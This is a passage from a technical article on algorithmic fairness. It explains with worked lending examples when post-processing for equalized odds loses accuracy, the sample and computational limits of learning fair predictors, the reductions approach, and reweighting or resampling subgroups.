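The lender could instead have approved the applicants with good payment records. That rule approves 80% of the repayers in each group (360 of 450 and 40 of 50) and 20% of the defaulters (10 of 50 and 90 of 450), so it satisfies equalized odds. It is wrong 20% of the time. No equalized odds predictor does better, because the best score has the same ROC curve in both groups, and this rule is the point on that curve with the lowest overall error. The necessary accuracy loss is therefore 10 percentage points, and correcting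 the classifier's answers adds an avoidable 30.

For other values of $\varepsilon$, the best classifier has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the payment record $2\varepsilon$, and the corrected classifier one half, so the unnecessary loss of accuracy is largest when prediction is easiest. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error rates are 1%, 2% and 50%.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement, but it also leads to 50% error, because a group whose members all have the same chance of approval has equal true and false positive rates. If the lender lets the rates differ by up to 0.1 between groups, the error falls only to 46%. These results don't contradict the near-optimality theorem. The distance $d$ between the classifier's yes-or-no output and the Bayes optimal score is 1, the largest possible value, so the bound allows any error.

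### What the score adds

The Bayes optimal score takes the four values in the last column of the table, so a lender who has it can recover each person's payment record. A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approves exactly the people with good records, with no coin flips. Compared with the most accurate classifier, the lender refuses 130 more people in group 1, of whom 90 would have repaid, and approves 130 more in group 0, of whom 90 will default. That is a net 50 extra mistakes in each group, which accounts for the 10 points of accuracy that must be lost.

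This works even if the scores are poor estimates of the probabilities. Thresholds within a group depend only on the order of the scores, so it is enough for the model to rank good records above poor ones in each group. The correction fails only because the classifier's output contains no information about the payment record.

A lender that trains its own model could also remove group membership from the features. This seldom helps, but here the only feature left is the payment record, which is unrelated to group membership among people with the same outcome.

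*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) proves that correcting a yes-or-no classifier afterwards is equivalent to training under equalized odds with extra constraints. Among people with the same group and the same original answer, the corrected predictor must approve actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate. Approving people by payment record violates this, since it approves 80% of group 1's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, although the classifier gave them all the same answer. Training with the fairness requirement can therefore never do worse than correcting the classifier's answers, given the same loss, the same set of possible predictors and unlimited data. Tang and Zhang note that this is compatible with Hardt and colleagues' result, which concerns corrections of the score.

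Correcting labels is much safer when the classifier is already close to equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if its true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most $\alpha$ between the groups, an exact correction adds at most $\alpha$ to the error. The classifier that copies the group has a gap of 1, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on its added error. They concluded that developers have to take non-discrimination into account during training, and their own procedure does so before it applies a correction.

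### Numbers that are really labels

The same failure can occur when a model outputs a number. Hinge loss, which is used to train classifiers called support vector machines, codes the two outcomes as +1 and −1. The loss is zero if the prediction is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise it is the amount by which the prediction falls short. The predictor with the lowest expected hinge loss outputs +1 or −1, whichever outcome is more likely, so you can't tell from its output how likely that outcome is.

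With Woodworth and colleagues' distribution, this predictor again copies the group. Its hinge loss is 0.2, because it is wrong 10% of the time and each mistake has a loss of 2. Predicting from the payment record alone gives a hinge loss of 0.4, or $4\varepsilon$ in general. The best correction of the group-copying predictor outputs 0 for everybody, which gives a hinge loss of 1.

Squared loss doesn't have this problem if the developer puts no limits on the model, because predicting the true probability minimises it. Woodworth and colleagues note that the favourable theorem extends to any strictly convex loss, meaning one whose curve has no straight stretches. Logistic loss, which is commonly used to train classifiers, is strictly convex.

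### When the model can't use every feature

Their second example shows that even squared loss fails when the hypothesis class is too narrow. The distribution is the same, but the developer allows only linear predictors that use a single feature. The best of these uses the group, predicting 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0, and has a squared loss of 0.09.

| Predictor | Squared loss |
|---|---|
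| Best single-feature predictor (uses the group) | 0.09 |
| Best non-discriminatory single-feature predictor (uses the payment record) | 0.16 |
| Best correction of the first predictor (0.5 for everyone) | 0.25 |

The payment record gives predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, with a loss of $2\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2 = 0.16$. The corrected predictor can't depend on the group and has nothing else to depend on, so it predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its loss is 0.25, which is no better than guessing.

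The developer doesn't have to ban features explicitly. Woodworth and colleagues also considered a limit on the total size of a linear model's weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.3, the best predictor puts all its weight on the group and none on the payment record. Correcting it again gives a loss of 0.25, while the payment record alone would give about 0.18. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0.24, apparently because of a sign error.)

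*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that correcting a score is about as accurate as using the best fair model in a hypothesis class if the score is close enough to multicalibrated. A multicalibrated score is right on average at each level, both within each group and among the people whom any given model in the class would approve. This is a weaker condition than being the Bayes optimal score, which nobody can learn in general. The main proof is for equal false positive rates, and the paper adapts it to other criteria.

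In the single-feature example, the score that copies the group is calibrated within groups, because 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay. But it isn't multicalibrated, because people in group 1 all score 0.9, while those with good records repay 97% of the time and those with poor records 69% of the time. A check for multicalibration would reveal the missing feature before anyone attempted a correction.

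The guarantee is loose, though. If $\alpha$ measures how far the score is from being multicalibrated, the bound on the extra error is $5\alpha + 4\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is about 4 percentage points even when $\alpha = 0.0001$.

### How extreme does the case have to be?

The base rates in Woodworth and colleagues' example are 90% and 10%, much further apart than in most real data. If they were 60% and 40%, the most accurate classifier would use the same payment record, which is 80% accurate, and ignore the group, so there would be nothing to correct. The group outweighs the record only when one base rate is above 80% and the other is below 20%.

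But correcting with labels alone can lose more accuracy than necessary without losing all of it. In the ancestry and wealth scenarios from Hardt and colleagues, a lender that had only the best predictor's yes-or-no answers would have an error of 34% instead of 16%. The table compares that case with a milder one, in which the legitimate feature is equally informative but the base rates are 60% and 40%.

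| Base rates | Most accurate predictor | Correcting its score | Correcting its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, payment record | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 88% and 12%, continuous feature | 8% | 16% | 34% |
| 60% and 40%, continuous feature | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.4% |

In the last row, equalized odds lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point if the lender corrects the score. Correcting the labels instead lowers it by another 3.5 points. With the score, the lender can change the decisions about people near the threshold, which loses little accuracy. With only the labels, it has to pick people at random, including some whose answers were almost certainly right.

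### Which real situations look like this

An organisation that buys a model from a vendor may be unable to change how it is trained. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives two common reasons: the vendor retrains on its own schedule, or the interface returns predictions without showing how the model was built. If those predictions are only yes or no, the buyer has to rely on correction in the setting where it can lose the most accuracy unnecessarily.

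Many vendors do return scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied the systems that colleges buy to predict which students will drop out. The contracts generally forbid the college to inspect or change the model, but the college typically gets a calibrated probability for each student. The college is therefore much better off than the lender with only labels, unless the vendor's model left out something important. Even then, a buyer that has the features can fit a second model to them and use both models.

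Language models are in between. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) note in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that closed commercial models return only their output text and, at best, the probabilities of the words they chose from. A developer can turn those probabilities into a score. If they aren't available, the developer can ask the same question several times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a probability.

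The quality of such a score depends on how the developer obtains it. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that training models to follow instructions pushed their multiple-choice scores towards the extremes, however uncertain the outcome was. This resembles the hinge loss case, where the number is little more than a label. It is less damaging if the extreme scores still rank people correctly, and the multiple-choice scores generally had strong predictive signal. Asking for a numeric probability made the models much better calibrated but slightly worse at ranking people.

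The single-feature example resembles models that developers deliberately keep simple, such as a short scorecard that a loan officer can work out by hand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can make group membership useful for prediction. In their setup, the group has no effect on a person's true qualifications, but one group has fewer highly qualified members. If a college stops reading admissions essays, strong writers from the disadvantaged group lose a way to show their ability. Membership in that group now also predicts a weaker essay, so a college that cares only about accuracy has a new reason to count membership against applicants.

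Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with American rules that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such rules took effect. Employers may have used race as a substitute for the missing information. If a developer drops features like these but keeps group membership, the result is closer to Woodworth and colleagues' second example, and a correction afterwards has less information to use.

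The counterexamples are a poor match for a model that uses many features, trains on squared or logistic loss and passes on its full score. Such a model would have to lose nearly all the legitimate information for the correction to fail as badly as it does in the counterexamples. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) says it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found no sign of it in census data, probably because the models' scores were already close to Bayes optimal.

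## Can an accurate non-discriminatory predictor be learned from limited data?

A developer who knows the whole population can avoid the counterexamples in the previous section by building equalized odds into training. A real lender, however, has only a sample of past borrowers. Woodworth and colleagues find that a lender with enough data can come close to the best non-discriminatory predictor in its hypothesis class, but that the computation may take too long to be practical.

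### What a sample can confirm

Nobody can confirm exact equalized odds from a sample, because two groups whose rates match in the sample almost certainly differ a little in the population. Requiring an exact match in the sample doesn't work either. If one group has two repayers and the other has three, the true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if the lender approves all the repayers or none of them.

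Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. Write $\gamma_{ya}$ for the share of people with outcome $y$ in group $a$ whom the predictor approves, so that $\gamma_{1a}$ is the group's true positive rate and $\gamma_{0a}$ its false positive rate. A predictor is α-discriminatory if its gap $\Gamma$ is at most $\alpha$:

$$\Gamma = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} |\gamma_{y0} - \gamma_{y1}| \le \alpha.$$

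The definition compares rates within each group, which protects small groups. Suppose younger people who would repay make up 1% of applicants. Refusing all of them changes only 1% of all decisions, so a tolerance of 0.1 on shares of the whole population would allow it. Under the definition, their true positive rate is zero, and the gap between groups is obvious.

To test a predictor, the lender measures the gap in its sample and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds $\alpha/2$. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the test clears an exactly non-discriminatory predictor, and catches one with a gap of at least $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sample size satisfies

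$$n > \frac{16 \ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2 P_{\min}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. A predictor whose gap lies between 0 and $\alpha$ may get either verdict.

Suppose the rarest combination makes up 2% of applicants and the lender wants to detect a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 517,000 cases, including about 10,300 from the rarest combination. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of cases, and halving the rarest combination's share doubles it. The formula's constant of 16 is cautious. By a normal approximation, about 400 people from the rarest combination would be enough if the other combinations are much larger, but that still means 20,000 cases overall, which is more than many organisations have.

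### Training on one half, correcting on the other

Woodworth and colleagues' learning procedure splits the sample in two. On the first half, the lender looks for the predictor in its hypothesis class that makes the fewest mistakes among those whose gap on that half is below a small tolerance. On the second half, it applies Hardt and colleagues' correction to that predictor, again with a small tolerance. In the payment-record example, the training step rules out the classifier that copies the group, because its gap is 1, and picks the payment record, so the correction changes almost nothing.

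Let $Y^*$ be the most accurate exactly non-discriminatory predictor in the class and $\tilde{Y}$ the final predictor. Let $V$ be the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns the class can fit (for linear rules on 50 features, it is 51). Then, with high probability and for suitable tolerances,

$$\mathrm{error}(\tilde{Y}) \le \mathrm{error}(Y^*) + C_1\sqrt{\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{nP_{\min}}}, \qquad \Gamma(\tilde{Y}) \le C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{nP_{\min}}},$$

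where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed constants. So the lender gets close to the accuracy of the best non-discriminatory predictor and has only a small gap between groups. Both margins shrink as the rarest cell fills up. The complexity of the model affects the accuracy margin but not the gap.

Without the correction, the complexity of the class of rules affects the gap too. Woodworth and colleagues proved this with a class containing many flawed rules that can look perfect by luck. Suppose the lender has 1,000 training cases, and younger repayers are 2% of applicants. It considers 1,000 rules whose only mistake is refusing 30% of younger repayers, and one rule that is wrong about 30% of applicants in each group. Each of the 1,000 rules has a $0.994^{1000}$ chance, about 0.24%, of making no mistakes on the sample. If they err independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them looks perfect.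 Such a rule also shows no gap on the sample, so the training step picks it, although its true gap is 0.3.

The correction step uses fresh cases to adjust a single rule. It sets only four probabilities, so it has little room to overfit, however many rules the training step tried. In the example, the second half of the data would contain about 20 younger repayers, and the rule would refuse roughly 30% of them, so the correction would withdraw a similar share of older applicants' approvals. An estimate from 20 people is rough, but its error doesn't depend on the size of the hypothesis class.

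Closing the gap left after training can't reduce accuracy by much, because an exact correction raises the error by at most the size of the gap, as the previous section mentioned. Suppose the false and true positive rates are 0.20 and 0.76 in one group and 0.25 and 0.80 in the other. Both groups can reach the point (0.25, 0.76), which combines the higher false positive rate with the lower true positive rate. In each combination of group and outcome, the share of wrong decisions rises by no more than the original gap, here 0.05. The total error is a weighted average over the four combinations, so it can't rise by more than that. If the groups are the same size and half of each are actual positives, it rises by 2.25 percentage points.

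To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best error and within $\alpha$ of equality, the lender needs a sample proportional to

$$\frac{1}{P_{\min}}\left(\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

The second term matches the test above. Making a predictor nearly non-discriminatory therefore takes about as much data as testing whether it is, not counting the data needed to learn an accurate predictor.

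The comparison with $Y^*$ can be weak, because in some hypothesis classes the only exactly non-discriminatory predictors give everyone the same answer, and matching one of those is easy.

### Why the computation may be hopeless

The training step requires finding the predictor with the fewest mistakes, and for almost any interesting hypothesis class nobody knows a fast way to do this. Developers usually minimise a convex loss instead, such as hinge loss, with a linear model. Woodworth and colleagues showed that this workaround fails in the worst case if the predictor's yes-or-no answers must also satisfy equalized odds. Finding a linear predictor with an equalized-odds gap below 1/8, and a hinge loss within 1/8 of the lowest possible under exact equalized odds, can then take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features. They state the theorem as "exponential time",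 but their proof establishes only this weaker claim.

The proof starts from a dataset on which good linear rules exist but are hard to find. Woodworth and colleagues make the people in it a small group, one sixteenth of a new population. The other group contains only two kinds of people, and a simple rule classifies them exactly as accurately as the best linear rule classifies the small group. A learner that minimized only total loss could fit the large group and guess on the small one. Equalized odds rules this out because it requires nearly the same error rates in both groups. A fast non-discriminatory learner would therefore also quickly solve the original learning problem.

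Such solvers probably don't exist. Daniely (2015) proved in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that even when some linear rule is wrong about only a tiny share of cases, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to do noticeably better than a coin flip. This holds even if the algorithm may return any kind of rule. The proof depends on an unproved assumption about K-XOR formulas.

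A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on $n$ yes-or-no variables, each requiring that either an odd or an even number of $K$ particular variables be "yes". If the list is random and long, no assignment of the variables satisfies much more than half of it. An algorithm refutes random formulas if it can reliably tell them from formulas in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. This is easy when an assignment satisfies every constraint, because the algorithm can solve the list as a system of linear equations. When a fixed share of constraints may fail, the best known algorithms need about $n^{K/2}$ constraints. Daniely assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with $n^{c\sqrt{K}\log K}$ constraints, for some constant $c$. For large $K$ this is far fewer than $n^{K/2}$, so even an algorithm that needed only $n^{K/3}$ constraints would not disprove the assumption.

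### Does the assumption still stand?

Assumptions like Daniely's sometimes turn out to be false. He had used a broader one in earlier work with Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, and Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it about a year later. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. For decades, researchers had used this conjecture about the difficulty of the logic problem 3-SAT to show that other problems are hard. The new algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) summarises, takes about $2^{n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps, which is less than the hypothesis allowed but still far more than polynomial. Daniely's assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the refutation does not contradict it.

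No known algorithm for K-XOR itself gets close. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) reports that researchers believe the $n^{K/2}$ threshold is tight for polynomial-time algorithms, and that nobody has beaten it even with algorithms that may guess a proof and only have to check it. Bangachev (2026) surveys the fastest attacks in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*. Several work below the threshold, but only when the share of wrong constraints shrinks as $n$ grows, and they solve an easier problem in which the satisfiable formula is itself random.

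Much of the evidence for hardness comes from lower bounds on sum-of-squares, a powerful family of algorithms, but other algorithms can do better. For a related kind of linear system, *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps where sum-of-squares needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$. Bangachev likewise notes that simple algebraic methods succeed at the easier problem in cases where the sum-of-squares bounds suggest they should fail. I consider Daniely's assumption plausible and unrefuted, but not safe to rely on.

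If that assumption proved false, a weaker hardness result would remain. Earlier proofs show that matching the best linear rule exactly is hard if any of several other assumptions holds, including the security of the lattice-based Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem. Combined with Woodworth and colleagues' construction, those proofs would rule out learners that stay fast as the permitted gap and excess loss shrink towards zero, but not learners allowed a gap and excess loss of 1/8. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no improved attack on the unstructured lattices that Ajtai–Dwork uses.

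The theorem concerns the worst case and uses artificial populations, so real credit data may be much easier to learn from. The theorem does explain why practical methods either weaken equalized odds or give up the guarantee of finding the best predictor.

### A weaker condition that a correction can satisfy for free

Woodworth and colleagues chose to weaken the condition. A score $R$ satisfies what they call equalized correlations if

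$$\sigma_{RA}\,\sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_{RY}\,\sigma_{YA},$$

where $\sigma_{RA}$ is the covariance between the score and the group, the other pairs work the same way, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The condition allows the score to vary with the group only as far as the outcome does, judged by straight-line relationships. For a linear model it is a single linear equation in the weights, so a developer can minimise a convex loss under it quickly.

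With squared loss, the developer doesn't even need to retrain. Let $\hat{R}$ be the best linear score, trained without any fairness requirement on all the features and the group, with every variable shifted to have mean zero. Write $b = \sigma_{YA}/\sigma_Y^2$. The best linear score with equalized correlations is

$$R^* = \hat{R} - \kappa\,(A - b\hat{R}), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_{YA} - b\,\sigma_{\hat{R}Y}}{\sigma_A^2 - 2b\,\sigma_{YA} + b^2\sigma_{\hat{R}Y}}.$$

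The formula uses only the old score, the group and a few covariances. This loses no accuracy, because moving the weights in one particular direction satisfies the single linear equation with the least added error. Since the group is one of the features, that move just adds a multiple of $A$ and a multiple of $\hat{R}$.

The payment-record population shows the correction at work. Code the outcome, the group $A$ and the payment record $X$ as +1 and −1. The best linear score is $\hat{R} = 0.281X + 0.665A$, which relies mostly on the group. Here $b = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 1.422$, so

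$$R^* = 2.138\hat{R} - 1.422A = 0.6X.$$

The group cancels out, leaving the best linear prediction from the payment record alone. The correction works because the original model used both features. It would still fail for the restricted models in the counterexamples, which don't use the payment record.

Equalized correlations can be much weaker than equalized odds. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it only requires a weighted sum of two gaps to be zero: the gap between the groups' average scores among repayers and the same gap among defaulters. A score that is too high for older repayers and too low for older defaulters can pass. Even when the average scores match, their spreads can differ, and a common threshold then gives unequal error rates. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent for linear predictors if the features, the group and the outcome jointly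 follow a normal distribution, but a yes-or-no outcome is never normally distributed.

### Turning the constraint into weights

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) objected that methods that relax the criterion usually need strong assumptions about the data and work only for particular kinds of model. They keep the criterion, up to a tolerance, and use the developer's existing learning algorithm to do the difficult search.

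The method resembles a game between two players. One player picks a classifier. The other sets a penalty for violating each fairness constraint and raises it for the constraints the classifiers have been violating. Given the current penalties, each training case has one loss for a yes and another for a no, and the first player's best move is the classifier with the lowest total loss. Finding it is an ordinary weighted classification problem, in which each case's label is the answer with the lower loss and its weight is the difference between the two losses.

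Suppose a lender wants demographic parity between two groups of equal size, and it has been approving too few younger applicants. Every mistake has a loss of 1 before adjustment. The current adjustments add 0.2 to the loss for approving an older applicant and subtract 0.2 from the loss for approving a younger one.

| Training case | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
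| Older, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Older, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Younger, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Younger, defaulted | 0 | 0.8 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The next classifier therefore gives more weight to younger applicants who repaid and older applicants who defaulted. If the adjustment exceeded 1, some labels would flip, and the algorithm would learn to refuse older applicants who had repaid. For equalized odds, the adjustments differ by outcome as well as by group. The method can also handle equal opportunity and several other criteria, but not calibration, because calibration groups people by the prediction they received.

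After many rounds, the average of all the classifiers comes close to the best trade-off. The final predictor picks one of them at random for each case, without needing to know the person's group. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of model, its excess error over the best mixture of classifiers satisfying the constraints shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its excess violation of each constraint shrinks like one over the square root of the number of cases in the relevant cell. Both excesses grow with model complexity, as they do for Woodworth and colleagues' training step without the correction.

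The guarantee also assumes an algorithm that solves each weighted problem exactly, and the hardness result applies again at this step. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which solve these problems only approximately. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives on four datasets, up to statistical uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues' correction lowered disparities to a level indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than Agarwal and colleagues' method did at a similar disparity.

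A developer who doesn't want randomized decisions can train classifiers over a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and keep the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. The grid covers one weight for demographic parity or two for equalized odds when there are two groups, but three or six when there are four, which Agarwal and colleagues found took too much computation. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, covers the AIF360 toolkit's version of this search and warns that two groups can differ by up to twice the user's tolerance. This can happen because the constraint compares each group with the overall average, so one group can be above it and another below.

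### When people don't reveal their group

Every method described so far needs group labels for training, and the law can make them hard to get. American credit card companies may not ask applicants about their race but must still show that their decisions don't discriminate. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) studied a compromise in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*. A random mechanism sometimes changes the group a person reports before the lender sees it, so the lender never knows anyone's group for certain.

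Suppose the device reports the true group 75% of the time, the two groups are equally common among repayers, and their true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The reported groups are mixtures of the real ones, so their rates are $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$ and 0.5. The measured gap is therefore 0.2, half the real one. A lender that ignored the noise would conclude that it met a tolerance of 0.2 when the real gap was 0.4.

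If the predictor never uses the reported group, the reported groups have equal rates exactly when the real groups do. The lender knows how often the device gives a false answer, so it can correct for the mixing and estimate the real gap, though the noise makes this estimate less precise. Mozannar and colleagues' error bound grows with the square of a privacy penalty, which is 1.5 for this device and 1 for truthful answers. Keeping the bound the same takes about five times as many people as it would with truthful answers.

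A predictor that uses the reported group can have equal rates for the reported groups and still discriminate between the real ones, so Hardt and colleagues' correction fails if the lender simply substitutes reported groups for real ones. Mozannar and colleagues adapted the two-step procedure to train with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction on the reported groups, then correct the predictor using the recovered rates of the real groups. The lender still uses each applicant's reported group at decision time, but the constraint applies to the real groups.

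## What does reweighting or resampling subgroups do to a model?

Agarwal and colleagues' reduction changes the weights on the training cases after every round. An older and simpler method sets them once, before training, by counting. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing. Each training case from group $a$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

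$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of such cases that the data would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that the data actually contain.

Suppose a lender has records on 50 older borrowers, of whom 30 repaid, and 50 younger ones, of whom 10 repaid. Half the borrowers are older and 40% of all borrowers repaid, so older borrowers who repaid would make up 20% of the data if age and repayment were unrelated. They make up 30%, so reweighting gives each of them a weight of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

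| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, repaid | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Older, defaulted | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Younger, repaid | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Younger, defaulted | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group repay. Group sizes and labels stay the same. The weights remove any link between group and outcome, so the method aims at demographic parity.

### Weights, copies and deletions

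Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also tried drawing a new dataset at random, with replacement, in the weighted proportions. A developer can reach the same proportions by only deleting cases (undersampling) or only copying them (oversampling). These methods preserve different amounts of information. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. For case weights $w$, it equals $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$.

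| Method | Older repaid / defaulted | Younger repaid / defaulted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 30 / 20, weighted | 10 / 40, weighted | 83 |
| Oversampling | 30 / 45 | 30 / 45 | about 80 |
| Undersampling | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 50 |
| One random draw with replacement | 20 / 30 | 20 / 30 | about 46 |

Oversampling makes the dataset bigger without adding information, because copying ten younger repayers three times still gives data on only ten people. Undersampling discards half the data. A single random draw does worst here because it leaves out some people and repeats others by chance, but this matters less if the algorithm draws a new sample at every training step.

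Kamiran and Calders also tested "preferential sampling", which ranks people with a preliminary model and then copies or deletes the ones closest to the decision boundary. On the census income data, a decision tree's rate of favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

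The choice between reweighting and undersampling also affects accuracy when one outcome is rare. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained models to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the writer's variety of English (African American or Standard American) as the protected attribute. As they varied the share of happy tweets in the training data from 20% to 80%, accuracy held steady with reweighting but not with undersampling. Their weights gave all four combinations of mood and dialect equal total weight, matching the test set, while their undersampling kept the uneven share of happy tweets. Part of reweighting's advantage probably comes from this match with the test set.

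### Balanced data, unbalanced predictions

Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a model trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to make more discrimination-free predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), a comparison of fair classifiers, notes that this assumes the predictions are reasonably close to the actual outcomes.

If a flexible model sees each borrower's group and estimates probabilities accurately, reweighing has the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. The weights multiply the odds of repayment by 0.67/1.5 = 0.44 for older borrowers and by 2/0.75 = 2.67 for younger ones. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores is therefore equivalent to thresholds of 0.69 (older) and 0.27 (younger) on the old ones. Hardt and colleagues' correction searches for the thresholds that equalise the rates, whereas reweighing sets them from the base rates alone, regardless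 of how the scores are distributed.

Those thresholds can easily miss. Suppose the only other feature is the borrower's payment record.

| | Borrowers | Repaid | Original score | Score after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, good record | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Older, poor record | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Younger, good record | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Younger, poor record | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

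With a threshold of 0.5, the original model approves everyone with a good record, which is 60% of the older group and 20% of the younger one. The reweighed model approves the same people, because every score has changed but none has crossed the threshold. The gap in approval rates is still 40 percentage points.

Boosting trains a long series of simple rules, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier rules got wrong. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) adjust the case weights before each round until the total weight on positive cases is nearly the same in both groups. They call this a "reweighting surrogate" for fairness because it constrains the training weights and they have no theorem linking that constraint to the final predictions.

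They do prove a guarantee on training error, which weakens as the adjusted weights move further from the ones boosting would have used. The guarantee holds only if each rule's advantage over guessing is larger than a penalty for that distance. In the run on Adult that they examined in detail, the average advantage was 0.13 and the average penalty was 0.33, so the guarantee did not apply, although the training loss did fall.

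They also tested ordinary reweighing. On Adult it cut the gap in true positive rates between the sexes from 0.185 to 0.115, while accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 85.3%. On COMPAS the gap between Black and white defendants fell only from 0.188 to 0.179. One reason they suggest is that the COMPAS groups have more similar base rates, so balancing changes less. The threshold calculation above supports this. For a flexible model that sees the group, reweighing would be equivalent to thresholds of about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men on Adult, but about 0.43 for white and 0.55 for Black defendants on COMPAS.

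The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders found that cleaning the data had more effect on unstable learners, such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when a few training cases change. Large neural networks can fit every training case whatever its weight, in which case the weights may have little lasting effect.

Balancing can also fail, depending on how the features were generated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high, after adding a strip of coloured noise whose colour usually matched the correct answer. Accuracy on the worst-off subgroup was 38% with the original training data. Balancing digit and colour with Kamiran and Calders's formula raised it to 84%.

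They then made the colour depend on both the digit and a hidden second factor, and balanced the digit against that factor. One colour now appeared only on low digits, so it still predicted the label in the balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was zero on test images without this dependence. Another variant added a green cross whose position was also related to the digit, and balancing only the noise left worst-group accuracy at 56%. A developer who balances one attribute has to know what else in the data could predict the outcome.

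### Weighting for the people a model will serve

Weights can also make the training data resemble the population that a model will serve. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a health model trained at academic hospitals, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where the group makes up 30%. Ordinary training gives the minority 10% of the influence on the model when it should have 30%.

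Importance weighting corrects this. With 1,000 training cases, the developer gives each of the 100 minority patients a weight of 3 and each of the other 900 a weight of 0.78. The training objective now matches the region. But the model depends heavily on 100 people, and the peculiarities of those 100 count three times as much. If $\lambda$ is the minority's share of the total weight, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the minority and the majority in the data, the effective sample size is

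$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2/n_1 + (1-\lambda)^2/n_0}.$$

The effective sample size is 1,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 900 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 692 at $\lambda = 0.3$. The first step towards the target reduces it by 100 cases and the second by another 208.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, had argued that the usual weights are suboptimal because they ignore this cost. They adjusted the weights and the model together, and predictions on new data improved. Asiaee and Aryan derived a simple formula for the compromise. They bounded the extra error by a term that grows with the square of the distance between $\lambda$ and the target share, plus a term that grows as the effective sample size falls. The $\lambda$ that minimises the bound is

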